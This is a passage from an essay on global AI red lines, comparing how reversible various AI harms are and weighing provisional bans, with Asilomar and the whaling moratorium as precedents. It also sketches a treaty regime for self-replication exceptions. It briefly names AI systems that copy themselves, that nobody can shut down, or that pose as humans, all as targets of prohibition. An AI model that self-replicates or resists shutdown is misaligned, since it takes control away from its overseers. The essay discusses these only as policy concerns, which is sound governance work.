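| Mass manipulation | Hard after an election | Difficult | Weeks or months | Moderate |
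| Mass surveillance | Partly | Often secret | Months or years | Moderate |
| Harm to children through chatbots | Often only partly | Often late | Months or years | Moderate |
| Social scoring | Mostly | Usually, if people receive reasons | Weeks or months | Weak |
| Posing as a human | Mostly | Usually, in the end | Minutes to days | Weak |

Social scoring is the clearest case where precedent can work. If a welfare agency wrongly refuses a family its allowance, a court can order the agency to pay and tell other agencies what the law forbids. The family may have lost its home in the meantime, which is a serious injustice, but the court still functions and its ruling benefits the next family.

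Mass surveillance is harder to classify because its harm builds slowly but may eventually weaken the courts. A government that uses AI to track judges, journalists and opposition lawyers could make it very difficult for anyone to bring a case. Slow harm can also go unnoticed. The Global Call says that harms to children can be cumulative and "may not be immediately visible", so it asks for assessments before release and continuous monitoring afterwards.

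The four strong cases differ in how easily drafters could define them. The nuclear ban is nearly ready to use. Self-replication should also be manageable, since it involves "identifiable actions and outcomes", as *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* puts it, though drafters would still have to account for backups and partial copies. Help with weapons is harder to define. A ban on systems that nobody can shut down is the least settled, and it is also one of the cases where waiting for a court to interpret the wording would be most dangerous.

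### A ban that can shrink

As in the earlier cost example, a definition written early can still put the line in the wrong place and fail to prevent the irreversible harm. A third option is a provisional ban, in which governments prohibit a broad category at the start and permit parts of it as evidence accumulates. This is close to what Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports, because it restricts acts that people cannot reverse while keeping the choice to allow them later. People also learn from the first cases what is allowed, whereas under a vague standard they learn what is forbidden.

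Biologists did something similar in July 1974, when a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable containment. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them substantially within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

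Other temporary bans have lasted much longer. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted for a pause in commercial whaling and planned a review by 1990. The pause is still in force, partly because ending it would take three-quarters of the votes. Many people welcome that, but a developer asked to accept a "temporary" AI ban would have reason to doubt that it would end.

That suspicion is stronger when a ban ends only once developers prove their systems safe. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that many developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. If no available test can satisfy the regulator, a provisional ban becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

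*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's plan for the most capable models. Developers would accept limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and the limits would change as confidence in safety improved. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal does not specify where the thresholds would be or what would count as passing.

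A treaty could settle those questions for self-replication. It could ban all self-copying outside sealed test networks, name the body that may grant exceptions, and require that body to vote on each request within a fixed time and publish its reasons. It could also specify what evidence an applicant needs, such as repeated tests in which operators find and stop every copy.

The body should begin with exceptions it can withdraw. If it lets companies make automatic backups on their own servers and the feature proves dangerous, it can order them to switch the feature off. It should be much slower to let a developer publish the weights of a model that can copy itself, because published weights cannot be recalled.
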